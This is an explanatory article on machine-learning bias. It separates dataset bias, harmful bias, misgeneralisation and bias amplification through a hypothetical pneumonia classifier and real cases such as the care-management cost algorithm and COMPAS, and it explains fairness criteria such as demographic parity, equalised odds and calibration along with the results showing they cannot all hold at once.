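# Dataset Bias, Harmful Bias and Misgeneralisation in Machine Learning

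## What is the difference between dataset bias, harmful bias and misgeneralisation?

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. Dataset bias, harmful bias and misgeneralisation are different problems that can arise with this approach. Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the population or quantity it should represent. Harmful bias, short for socially harmful bias, is model behaviour that treats or portrays social groups in a way that violates a stated norm of fair treatment. A model misgeneralises when it fits its training data but behaves in an unintended way on other inputs, because it learned a different rule from the intended one. A further problem, bias amplification, occurs when a model's outputs link a group to an outcome more strongly than its training data do.

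People often use these terms loosely, and a single system can have several of the problems at once, but they need different fixes. For example, if a model has learned to copy unjust decisions, training it on more records of those decisions will make it copy them more accurately.

### How a model gets its rule

The examples from which a model learns are its training data. In the commonest setting each example pairs an input, such as a chest X-ray, with a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The model itself is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the label and $f_\theta$ for the function with parameters $\theta$. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far each output lies from its label, and standard training searches for the parameters with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

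$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This is empirical risk minimisation. The developer cares about the average loss over the people the model will eventually be used on, but the formula contains nothing about those people or about how the function should arrive at its answers.

If the training examples are a large, fair sample of those people and the labels are right, a low average loss in training is a reasonable guide to a low average loss in use. These conditions often do not hold. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or labels in training and those in use. The usual check is to set aside a random part of the dataset and test the model on it. This cannot reveal such a shift, because that part has the same peculiarities as the rest.

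Several quite different functions may also fit the same training data, a condition called underspecification. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two parameter settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, that both perform well on the training data but give different outputs on the test data. Which one the developer gets depends on the preferences built into the learning method and on chance, such as the random values training starts from.

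A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. A model may still use a protected attribute that has been left out of its inputs. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) reports how well classifiers predicted patients' attributes from medical images alone, measured by AUC. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen member of one class above a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers reached an AUC of about 0.98 for sex and about 0.94 for race from chest X-rays, but only 0.64 for sex from photographs of the retina.

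"Bias" also has older meanings. In statistics, the bias of an estimate is the gap between its average over many repeated samples and the true value. Engineers use the word for a constant that a model adds to its weighted inputs, and psychologists use it for systematic errors in human judgement. Arguments over unfair models aren't about any of these. But *Fantastic Biases (What are They) and Where to Find Them* (Barriere, 2024) reviews several such senses and finds an idea that still applies, that a bias is a deviation from some chosen norm or value and need not be bad. It therefore makes sense to ask what any alleged bias deviates from.

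### Two hospitals and a scanner mark

Suppose a company wants a pneumonia classifier for a city with two hospitals, North and South. North takes the sickest patients, and 36% of those it X-rays have pneumonia, compared with 4% at South. The company collects scans of 5,000 patients from each hospital, so 2,000 of the 10,000 patients have the disease. North's scanner prints a small mark in the corner of every image. A fifth of the patients at each hospital belong to an ethnic minority. They get pneumonia at the same rate as the other patients, but doctors miss a quarter of their cases. The labels come from the doctors' records, so 100 of the 400 minority patients with pneumonia are labelled healthy.

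**Dataset bias** is a mismatch between the data and what they are meant to represent, and this dataset has two. First, North treats only a tenth of the city's chest patients but supplies half the scans, so the pneumonia rate is 20% in the dataset and 7.2% across the city. The company can correct this by dividing each hospital's share of the city's patients by its share of the dataset. This gives each North scan a weight of 0.2 and each South scan a weight of 1.8, and the weighted disease rate is 7.2%. Second, 100 patients with pneumonia were missed, and reweighting cannot recover them because their scans are mislabelled. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, make the same distinction. Reweighting can correct a skewed mix of patients or disease rates, because the same image still means the same disease in every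 group. Mislabelling breaks that relation, and they think the most effective remedy, if not the only one, is to label the images again.

Jones and Glocker add a useful test: even a "perfect" model, one that makes no errors on its training data, would reflect a dataset bias. They also give a formal criterion. Split the image into the features that the disease causes, $X_Z$, and the features that carry information about the patient's group, $X_A$. The data are unbiased, in their sense, if the second set adds nothing once the first is known:

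$$p(y \mid x_Z) = p(y \mid x_Z, x_A)$$

The clinic's data do not meet this condition, because minority patients are less likely to be labelled "pneumonia" than other patients with the same shadow on the lung.

Whether the classifier learns this failure depends on how clearly the scan reveals the patient's group. Suppose 60% of a set of unclear scans come from patients with pneumonia, and the records label 60% of these scans as pneumonia among majority patients but only 45% among minority patients. A classifier that can tell the groups apart will learn both rates, while one that cannot will learn their average, weighted by each group's share of the scans: 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 60% = 57%. If the hospital recalls any patient whose score exceeds 50%, it will recall both groups using the second classifier, but only the majority patients using the first.

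Jones and Glocker tested this on eleven pairings of a medical image dataset with a patient attribute. For each pairing, they relabelled 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative, trained ten models on the corrupted labels and ten on the originals, and tested them all on clean data. They found no statistically significant loss of accuracy where a classifier could predict the group with an AUC below 0.9. Above that level, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further as the AUC rose. A model trained on biased data is therefore worth checking for bias, but it is not necessarily biased.

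To measure **bias amplification**, an auditor compares the classifier's outputs with the labels in its training data. In the unclear scans, 60% of majority patients and 45% of minority patients are labelled as having pneumonia, a difference of 15 percentage points. The classifier that can tell the groups apart learned these frequencies exactly, but with a 50% cut-off it flags all of the majority patients and none of the minority, a difference of 100 points. The auditor doesn't need to know which patients actually had pneumonia to make this comparison.

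**Misgeneralisation** occurs when the learned rule differs from the intended one on new inputs. The company wants a classifier that detects pneumonia from the appearance of the lungs. But 1,800 of the 2,000 patients with pneumonia have a marked scan, compared with 3,200 of the 8,000 without pneumonia, so the mark alone gives an AUC of 0.75. Using the mark lowers the average loss, so empirical risk minimisation gives no reason to leave it out. The link between the mark and the disease is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but is not part of the intended task. A decision rule that relies on such a correlation is called a shortcut.

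*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world from those created by faulty sampling. Within this city, the scanner mark is the first kind, because North's patients really are sicker and reweighting the scans doesn't remove the link. When South buys the same scanner, every image carries the mark, so it no longer helps predict risk. A classifier that relied only on the mark would then put a South patient's risk at 36% when it is 4%.

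*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case with real hospitals. The researchers pooled radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A neural network trained on data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

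To isolate the cause, the team built training sets that differed only in the prevalence of pneumonia at each hospital. With 5% at each, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a cue, but weaker evidence of how it did so. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) is one of several retellings that describe the pneumonia model as detecting a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. But a different network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital, picked out the token.

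**Harmful bias** is treatment of groups that violates a norm, and someone has to choose that norm. One possible norm is that people with pneumonia should have the same chance of detection whatever their ethnicity. The classifier that sends minority patients home violates it. Another is that the classifier should flag the same share of each group, which would have to be checked separately. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about which fairness criteria should govern which decisions. Jones and Glocker argue that every measure of bias, and every technique for reducing it, assumes that some causal routes from group to outcome are acceptable and others are not.

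Relying on the scanner mark does not disadvantage either group in particular, because both attend the two hospitals in equal proportion. If most minority patients had gone to South, most of their scans would have lacked the mark. The shortcut would then have lowered the scores of those who were sick, and the misgeneralisation would also have been a harmful bias.

Bernhardt and colleagues point out that flawed labels can also make a fairness test favour the wrong model. Suppose the company tests its classifier against the same doctors' records. A classifier that finds all 400 sick minority patients, and does equally well on the majority, will appear to raise 100 false alarms among the 1,700 minority patients recorded as healthy, a rate of nearly 6%, and none among majority patients. A classifier that copies the doctors' omissions will score perfectly on both groups, so it will look fairer.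 The company cannot detect this error from the records alone.

### One problem without the others

Researchers do not always distinguish between these comparisons. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations to see why researchers objected to them. In 44% of the papers, the objection was that the correlation would not hold on new data, and in 28% it was that the correlation would do harm; a paper could include both objections. Only 4% relied on the textbook definition, that the correlation is not causal. The two common objections do not always apply to the same correlation. For example, most nurses are women, so an image generator that draws every nurse as a woman relies on a correlation that will hold up well on new data, but people may still object to the pictures.

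Actual systems show the problems coming apart as well:

- When Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the coin that had always stood at the end of a video-game level, their agent generally ran past it to the end, a wrong goal that harmed no social group.
- A hiring model that faithfully copies discriminatory decisions has generalised as its labels taught it to and wrongs people all the same; Amazon's abandoned résumé scorer is the usual illustration, though Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, establishes that most of the past résumés came from men, not that the past decisions were discriminatory.
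- Before the 2012 US presidential election Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, polled Xbox players, 93% of them men against 47% of the electorate, and by weighting their estimate for each demographic cell by its share of the electorate came within 0.6 percentage points of the result.
- Language models that assigned jobs to four fictional groups with identical chances of success still steered the groups into different kinds of work, in an experiment by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*.

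An investigator who wants to say which problem a system has must therefore make the right comparison, and each comparison needs its own evidence.

| Problem | What to compare | Evidence needed | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset bias | The data with the population or quantity they stand for | A named population, and a measure of it from outside the dataset, such as city-wide figures or a fresh reading of the scans | 20% of patients ill in the data, 7.2% in the city; 300 minority cases on record, 400 in fact |
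| Bias amplification | The model's outputs with its training data | The link between group and outcome in both, calculated the same way | A 15-point difference in the labels becomes 100 points in the outputs |
| Misgeneralisation | The learned rule with the intended rule, on new inputs | A statement of the intended rule, a good fit to the training data, and test cases on which the two rules disagree | South's scans once they carry the mark |
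| Harmful bias | The treatment of groups with a norm | A stated norm, the group membership of the people affected, and outcomes reliable enough to judge by | Sick minority patients sent home more often than other sick patients |

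## How does bias enter a dataset?

Before training starts, people have already decided whom or what to sample, which records to draw on, what to measure and who will label the examples. Bias can enter with each decision. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, objected that the phrase "biased data" covers too many different problems to help anyone fix them, and they divided the sources of harm into six. Three of these concern the data:

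- Representation bias: the dataset has too few examples from some part of the population.
- Historical bias: the data describe the world accurately, but the world is not as the model's makers or users think it should be.
- Measurement bias: the recorded features or labels are poor substitutes for the quantities that matter.

The other three arise later, when developers fit one model to groups that need different ones, test it on unrepresentative data, or release it into a setting it was not built for.

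### Who is sampled

Researchers have long used ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, to train and compare image classifiers. About 45% of the photographs come from the United States, and most of the rest come from Western Europe or elsewhere in North America. Only 1% come from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a 2017 study by Shankar and colleagues which found that a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on several categories, such as "bridegroom", when the pictures came from countries like Pakistan or India. A groom in Lahore may wear a turban and an embroidered coat, and the classifier had few such pictures to learn from.

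Gaps in a dataset usually arise because some data is easier to collect. A survey run through a smartphone app misses many older and poorer people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. Medical records may cover only the patients whom doctors considered ill enough to screen. Ziad Obermeyer, an emergency physician and Berkeley professor, told Williams (2024) in the interview *Untangling AI Bias with Dr. Ziad Obermeyer* that most of the health algorithms in medical journals come from Palo Alto, Boston and Rochester, Minnesota.

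If the test data have the same gap, the developer won't notice it. Suresh and Guttag report that dark-skinned women appear in 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% of those in IJB-A, two common benchmarks for face analysis. A system that failed on all of these images could still score 95.6% on IJB-A.

### Name that dataset

Researchers can check a sample against population figures for each country, but they have no such figures for the visual world, which large image datasets are supposed to represent. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros compared datasets with each other instead. They trained a classifier to identify which of twelve datasets an image came from, and it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

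If the datasets were all random samples of one population, no classifier could beat guessing on new images. Suppose there are $K$ datasets, equally represented in the test, and let $p_k(x)$ be the probability density of image $x$ in dataset $k$. The best possible accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{K}\int \max_k \, p_k(x)\, dx,$$

which equals $1/K$ only if all the distributions are the same.

Over the next decade, researchers built much larger and more varied collections, partly in response to this result. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test on three of them: YFCC, which consists of Flickr photographs, and CC and DataComp, which pair images from the web with text. They trained a network on a million images from each and tested it on 10,000 others from each. The network classified 84.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.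 With six collections, accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers tried the three-way version, with unlimited time to browse labelled examples, and averaged 45.4%.

To check whether the network was just memorising images, Liu and He also trained it to tell apart three random subsets of YFCC. It could memorise small training sets perfectly, but it did no better than chance on new images. To check whether it relied on traces of file compression, they degraded the images. Accuracy was still 68.4% when they shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels. The human participants mentioned more ordinary clues, such as people and scenery in YFCC and products on white backgrounds in DataComp.

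An accuracy of 84.7% shows that the three collections all have different distributions. If two of them had the same distribution, even the best possible classifier could not exceed 66.7%, because it would have to guess between those two. At most one of the three can therefore be a fair sample of any given population. The rise from 39% to 84.7% does not mean that datasets have become more biased, since the later test had fewer options and a much stronger classifier.

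None of this establishes social harm. A surplus of white backgrounds harms nobody, and Liu and He point out that a dataset of indoor furniture would be mostly free of social bias while representing the world very badly. A low score would not rule out harmful bias either. If all three collections showed every nurse as a woman, a classifier could not use that pattern to tell them apart. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), a follow-up that looked for the exact differences between the collections, also left social fairness aside and studied how well each one covers real objects and concepts.

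The differences do hurt performance in practice. Liu and He trained a network on each of six collections and evaluated every network on all six. On each collection, the network trained on it did best. Researchers in other fields now use the test, and *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists applications to driving scenes, licence plates and fifteen sets of brain scans.

### What history the records contain

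A perfect sample can still produce a model that people object to. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should therefore return 5% women. Nobody can answer that from the data, and Google decided to show more women. Strictly speaking, historical bias of this kind is not dataset bias, because the dataset matches the population it represents.

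It can be hard to tell whether a dataset records an inequality or overstates it. University of California's *Three fixes for AI's bias problem* describes a study in which Douglas Guilbeault and Solène Delecourt had participants search Google News and Google Images for dozens of occupations and social categories. The gender bias in the images was four times that in the text, and in many cases it far exceeded real differences in society. A developer who trains a model on such images can't defend the result as an accurate reflection of the world.

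Amazon's abandoned hiring tool also learned from historical records. According to Fortune (2024), the tool was not given the applicants' gender, but after training on past résumés, mostly men's, it marked down new ones that contained the word "women's" or named a women's college.

The shortage of women does not by itself explain why the tool penalised the word "women's". Suppose 900 men and 100 women had applied and Amazon had hired a tenth of each group. The word would then not help predict who was hired, so training a model to predict hiring should not produce a penalty. A penalty could arise if Amazon had hired women at a lower rate, or if the tool scored résumés by their resemblance to those of past hires, since 90 of the 100 people hired in this example would be men. Dastin's report is consistent with both explanations. The remedy depends on which is correct, because a tool that rewards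 resemblance would penalise women even if every past decision had been fair.

### Which quantity is measured

Developers often lack data on the quantity they care about, so they train on a proxy label, which is a recorded quantity used in its place. For example, police data contain arrests rather than crimes, and a heavily policed neighbourhood will have more arrests than a lightly policed one with the same amount of crime.

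US health systems run "care management" programmes, which give extra help to patients with complex chronic illnesses. Places are limited, so the health systems use commercial software to score patients and offer places to those with the highest scores. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) reported that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The study covered one company's product, but Obermeyer told Williams that similar algorithms score about 150 million people in the US every year.

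The software was supposed to find patients with high health needs, but it predicted their health care costs. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, Obermeyer (2024) explained that health datasets have no variable called "future health needs", but they do have costs, and sick people usually generate costs. Patients who face discrimination or other barriers get less care for the same illness, so their costs are lower. Obermeyer added that this affects poorer, rural and less-educated patients as well as Black patients.

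Some invented numbers show how equal costs can hide unequal illness. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year for a White patient but only $1,500 for a Black patient, and the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000. A White patient then qualifies with three conditions, while a Black patient needs four. The predictions themselves may be perfect. Write $C$ for cost, $H$ for the number of conditions, $S$ for the score, and $B$ and $W$ for the two groups. Then

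$$E[C \mid S, B] = E[C \mid S, W] \quad\text{but}\quad E[H \mid S, B] > E[H \mid S, W].$$

An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would find nothing wrong. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, which revisited the case in 2025, notes that the original classifiers in the real software also predicted costs equally well for both groups.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulation, not from retraining the software on a better label. As NIHCM's *Research Insights* describes it, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. They separately tested other prediction targets,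 measuring bias by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same score. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, bias fell by 84% when the algorithm no longer predicted cost alone.

Obermeyer told Williams that predicting cost is a poor approach even for buyers who want to save money. The programmes save money by preventing emergencies such as strokes and amputations, so they should look for people who get little care now and will need expensive treatment later. A cost predictor tends to select people who already have good access to care. This argument depends on the programmes preventing emergencies, which is the reason health systems give for running them.

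The company whose software the researchers studied helped them build a less biased version before they published. Obermeyer says its response later took "a turn for the worse", which he blames on fear of litigation. In 2024 he told the Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, and that many developers still described cost predictors as measures of "health risks" or "health needs". He also discussed progress since the study in a June 2026 podcast interview, KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026). That November, Runquist (2026) warned in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that American health care was adopting AI faster than the governance needed to detect inequity.

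### Who assigns the labels

Sometimes no record exists to use even as a proxy, so developers ask people to judge each example. The labels then depend on who those people are and what they know. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied tweets that human raters had labelled for offensive or hateful language. In several widely used datasets, tweets with features of African-American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, were more likely to be labelled toxic. Models trained on these datasets learned the pattern and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in the dialect or its author identified as African American.

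This correlation could have arisen without bias if the tweets in the dialect really were more offensive on average. So the researchers ran an experiment that drew raters' attention to a tweet's dialect or to its author's likely race. Raters given this information were significantly less likely to call the tweet offensive. The wording had not changed, so the original labels depended at least partly on how raters read the tweets. The experiment is weaker evidence about which reading was right, because some raters may have become reluctant to criticise a Black author.

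No instrument measures offence, so a developer can't check a doubtful label the way a hospital can check a doubtful diagnosis with another test. A developer who wants better labels has to decide whose judgement should count. Asking more people like the original raters would give much the same labels.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Suppose an analyst estimates some quantity from $n$ independent examples. The expected squared error has two parts,

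$$E\big[(\hat\mu_n - \mu)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

where $\mu$ is the true value, $\hat\mu_n$ is the estimate, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single example and $b$ is the systematic gap between what the data measure and what the analyst wants to know. Collecting more examples shrinks the second term, which is sampling noise. The first term does not contain $n$.

The disease rate in the pneumonia dataset was 20%, against 7.2% in the city. An estimate from 100 scans would typically differ from 20% by about 4 percentage points, and one from 10,000 scans by about 0.4. The extra scans make the company more confident in a figure that is 12.8 points too high. Similarly, more medical bills would give a more precise estimate of what the health system spends on Black patients, but not of how sick they are.

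Suresh and Guttag describe two engineers who each try to fix a model by collecting more data on women. The first has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and it improves after she adds many more pictures of women. The second has a model that rates female job candidates too low, and adding more examples of women doesn't help, because the labels are human ratings and the new ratings have the same slant as the old ones.

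Collecting more data in the same way can help when a group is a small share of the population. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a fair sample of 1,000 people will contain only about 50 of its members, and a model may do badly on them. Suresh and Guttag count this as representation bias, but the sample matches the population, and the problem is noise from having so few examples. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 5,000 members of the group, which may well be enough.

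When a sample leaves out some people or things, adding variety can help more than adding data. Liu and He also trained a network on an equal mixture of their six image collections, keeping the total number of images the same. Its average loss across all six was lower than that of any network trained on a single collection.

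## By what standards is a model's bias harmful?

The care-management software was fair by the standard of equally accurate cost predictions, but biased by the standard that equally sick patients should have the same chance of extra help. Choosing between these standards means deciding what the programme owes its patients, which statistics cannot settle. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) similarly warns that fairness in criminal justice is an ethical and social concept, and that a tool that passes a statistical test may still do harm when people use it.

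### Harms of allocation and representation

A norm also has to specify what counts as harm. *The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, distinguishes two kinds. A system causes an allocative harm when it unfairly withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a job, a loan or medical care. It causes a representational harm when it demeans a group, repeats a stereotype about it or fails to recognise that it exists. In a keynote the same year, Crawford gave the example of Google Photos, which had labelled Black people as gorillas (Gizmodo, *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*). The label was harmful even though it did not deny anyone a job or a loan.

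One kind of harm can lead to the other. Crawford cited a 2013 report in which Latanya Sweeney found that searches for names associated with Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looked up an applicant might see one and reject the applicant. Crawford argued that the advertisements were harmful even outside hiring, because they affect how people see Black Americans in general.

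Researchers studying bias have often not said what harm it does. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Of these, 16% gave a vague reason for the work or none, and 32% expressed no apparent ethical concern, often focusing on performance instead. Thirty papers mentioned unfair allocation as a motive, but only four offered a way to measure or reduce it. Some researchers measured stereotypes in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, and assumed without testing that these would distort résumé screening. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They also want stereotyping treated as a harm in its own right, so that researchers can justify studying it without linking it to a later harm such as a lost job.

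*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models published by July 2024. More than half did not specify whether a model should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. One of these compares the jobs a model gives when completing "the woman worked as" and "the man worked as". If the jobs differ by gender exactly as they do in the workforce, a developer cannot tell from the score alone whether the model needs fixing.

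### What should be equal?

Researchers have turned several moral ideas about allocation into formulas. For example, a bank might use a model to approve loans. Let $A$ be an applicant's group, 1 or 2. Let $Y = 1$ if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, and let $\hat Y = 1$ if the bank approves the loan.

**Demographic parity** requires the same approval rate in both groups:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 2)$$

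Demographic parity reflects the moral idea that a benefit should reach each group in equal proportion, whatever caused the differences between them. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) describes this as a natural approach for someone who judges decisions by their consequences for groups. The formula does not contain the outcome $Y$, so biased records of past repayment cannot distort the check. Chouldechova considers the criterion well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require similar selection rates, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

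Demographic parity requires a bank to approve the same percentage of applicants from each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a bank could meet this standard by approving reliable applicants in one group and unreliable ones in the other. If the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity also rules out a model that predicts every repayment correctly.

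Their alternative, **equalised odds**, compares only people with the same true outcome:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 2, Y = y), \quad y \in \{0, 1\}$$

Under equalised odds, applicants who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to, and the same holds among applicants who would default. The moral idea is that no group should suffer more than its share of the model's mistakes. Hardt and colleagues also argue that this standard gives a bank that knows little about minority applicants a reason to collect better information, because it can no longer just reject the doubtful cases among them.

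**Equal opportunity** keeps only the half of this condition that concerns people who deserve the benefit:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = 1) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 2, Y = 1)$$

Reliable borrowers in the two groups get an equal chance of a loan, but the bank may treat future defaulters differently depending on their group. Both criteria depend on an accurate $Y$, so they can fail when the label is a poor proxy.

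**Calibration within groups** applies to scores. Let $S$ be the model's estimate of the probability of repayment. For every score $s$,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, A = 2) = s$$

Calibration requires that, in each group, 70% of the applicants with a score of 0.7 repay. The moral reason is that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that otherwise a loan officer would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. But calibration is a weak requirement. A bank could meet it perfectly by giving every applicant their group's average repayment rate as a score and ignoring everything else about them.

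**Counterfactual fairness** concerns individuals. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with an imagined version of the same person who belongs to another group. Let $X$ be the other recorded facts about the applicant and $U$ the unrecorded background factors that group membership does not cause. Write $\hat Y_g$ for the decision the model would make if the applicant belonged to group $g$ and $U$ stayed the same. Fairness to applicants from group 1 requires the following for all recorded facts $x$, and fairness to group 2 requires the same with the groups exchanged:

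$$P(\hat Y_1 = 1 \mid x, A = 1) = P(\hat Y_2 = 1 \mid x, A = 1)$$

The left side describes the decision for the applicant as they are. The right side describes the decision after the analyst changes the applicant's group and recalculates everything that the change would have affected, such as their employment. The moral idea is that nobody should lose out because of a disadvantage that came with their group. If an applicant has no job because an employer was prejudiced, the bank must not count the unemployment against them, even though it predicts default.

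The bank can't observe the applicant's alternative life, so it needs a causal model of how group membership affects everything else, and analysts may disagree about that model. The criterion is also closely related to demographic parity. If the background factors $U$ have the same distribution in both groups, a model that relies on them alone will approve both groups at the same rate. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* makes the stronger claim that the two criteria are basically equivalent.

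### Why a model cannot meet every standard

Suppose a tool predicts an outcome for two groups of 1,000 people each. The base rate, the share of people who have the outcome, is 50% in Group 1 and 20% in Group 2. In both groups, the tool's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and its true-positive rate (the share of people with the outcome whom it flags) are 60%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
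|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 120 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False flags | 200 | 80 |
| Precision | 300/500 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
| True-positive rate | 300/500 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
| False-positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

People without the outcome are four times as likely to get a false flag in Group 1 as in Group 2. This follows from the base rates. Chouldechova shows that in any group with base rate $p$,

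$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \cdot \text{TPR},$$

where FPR and TPR are the false-positive and true-positive rates. The first factor is 1 for Group 1 and 0.25 for Group 2, and the other two factors are the same for both groups. When base rates differ, a tool with equal precision therefore cannot satisfy equalised odds, unless its flags are all right or all wrong.

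The designer could equalise the false-positive rates by giving up equal precision. Falsely flagging another 240 people in Group 2 would raise its false-positive rate to 40%, but that would help nobody, and precision for Group 2 would fall to 27%. Improving the tool for Group 1 until it made only 50 false flags would lower that group's false-positive rate to 10%. Precision for Group 1 would then be 86%, so a flag would be stronger evidence against a member of Group 1 than against a member of Group 2.

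Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. Besides calibration within groups, they asked that people with the outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and that people without it should too. Call these two averages $u$ and $v$. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

$$p = p\,u + (1-p)\,v, \quad\text{or}\quad v = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-u).$$

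With a base rate of 50%, $v$ must equal $1-u$, and with a base rate of 20%, a quarter of $1-u$. Both can be true only if $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, which means perfect prediction. The three conditions are therefore compatible only when prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to one of these cases. The proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to human judges.

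### The COMPAS dispute

Both of these papers responded to an argument about COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked which defendants had a new arrest within two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) as medium or high risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 White defendants (23%). Among defendants who did have a new arrest, COMPAS had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk. It therefore overestimated the risk of Black defendants more often, which could keep them in jail, and underestimated the risk of White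 defendants more often.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, argued in its *Response to ProPublica* that the scores were not biased because they were equally predictive for both races. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants were arrested again. Since 51% of all Black defendants and 39% of all White defendants were arrested again, an unbiased rule would put more Black defendants in the higher-risk group. Northpointe also said that ProPublica's error rates were of no practical use to officials, who know a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend, and so need to know how often people with that score reoffend.

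ProPublica answered that the system looks different from the defendant's point of view. A person who will not reoffend has an interest in not being mistaken for someone who will, and this mistake was nearly twice as likely for Black defendants as for white defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

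The two sides divided by different totals, which are easy to confuse. ProPublica once described the 45% as the share of higher-risk Black defendants whom COMPAS had misclassified. By ProPublica's own counts, that share was 37% for Black defendants and 41% for White defendants.

Chouldechova's formula shows that some difference in error rates was unavoidable with these base rates and equal precision, but not that the difference had to be this large. If precision and true-positive rates had both been equal, the false-positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.6 times the rate for White defendants, but it was 1.9 times. COMPAS also flagged 72% of the Black defendants who were arrested again but only 52% of the White ones. The county could have narrowed that difference by using a separate cut-off for each race, but then it would have treated people with the same score differently.

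Both sides also used new arrests as a proxy for new crimes, so the differences in base rates and error rates may partly reflect policing.

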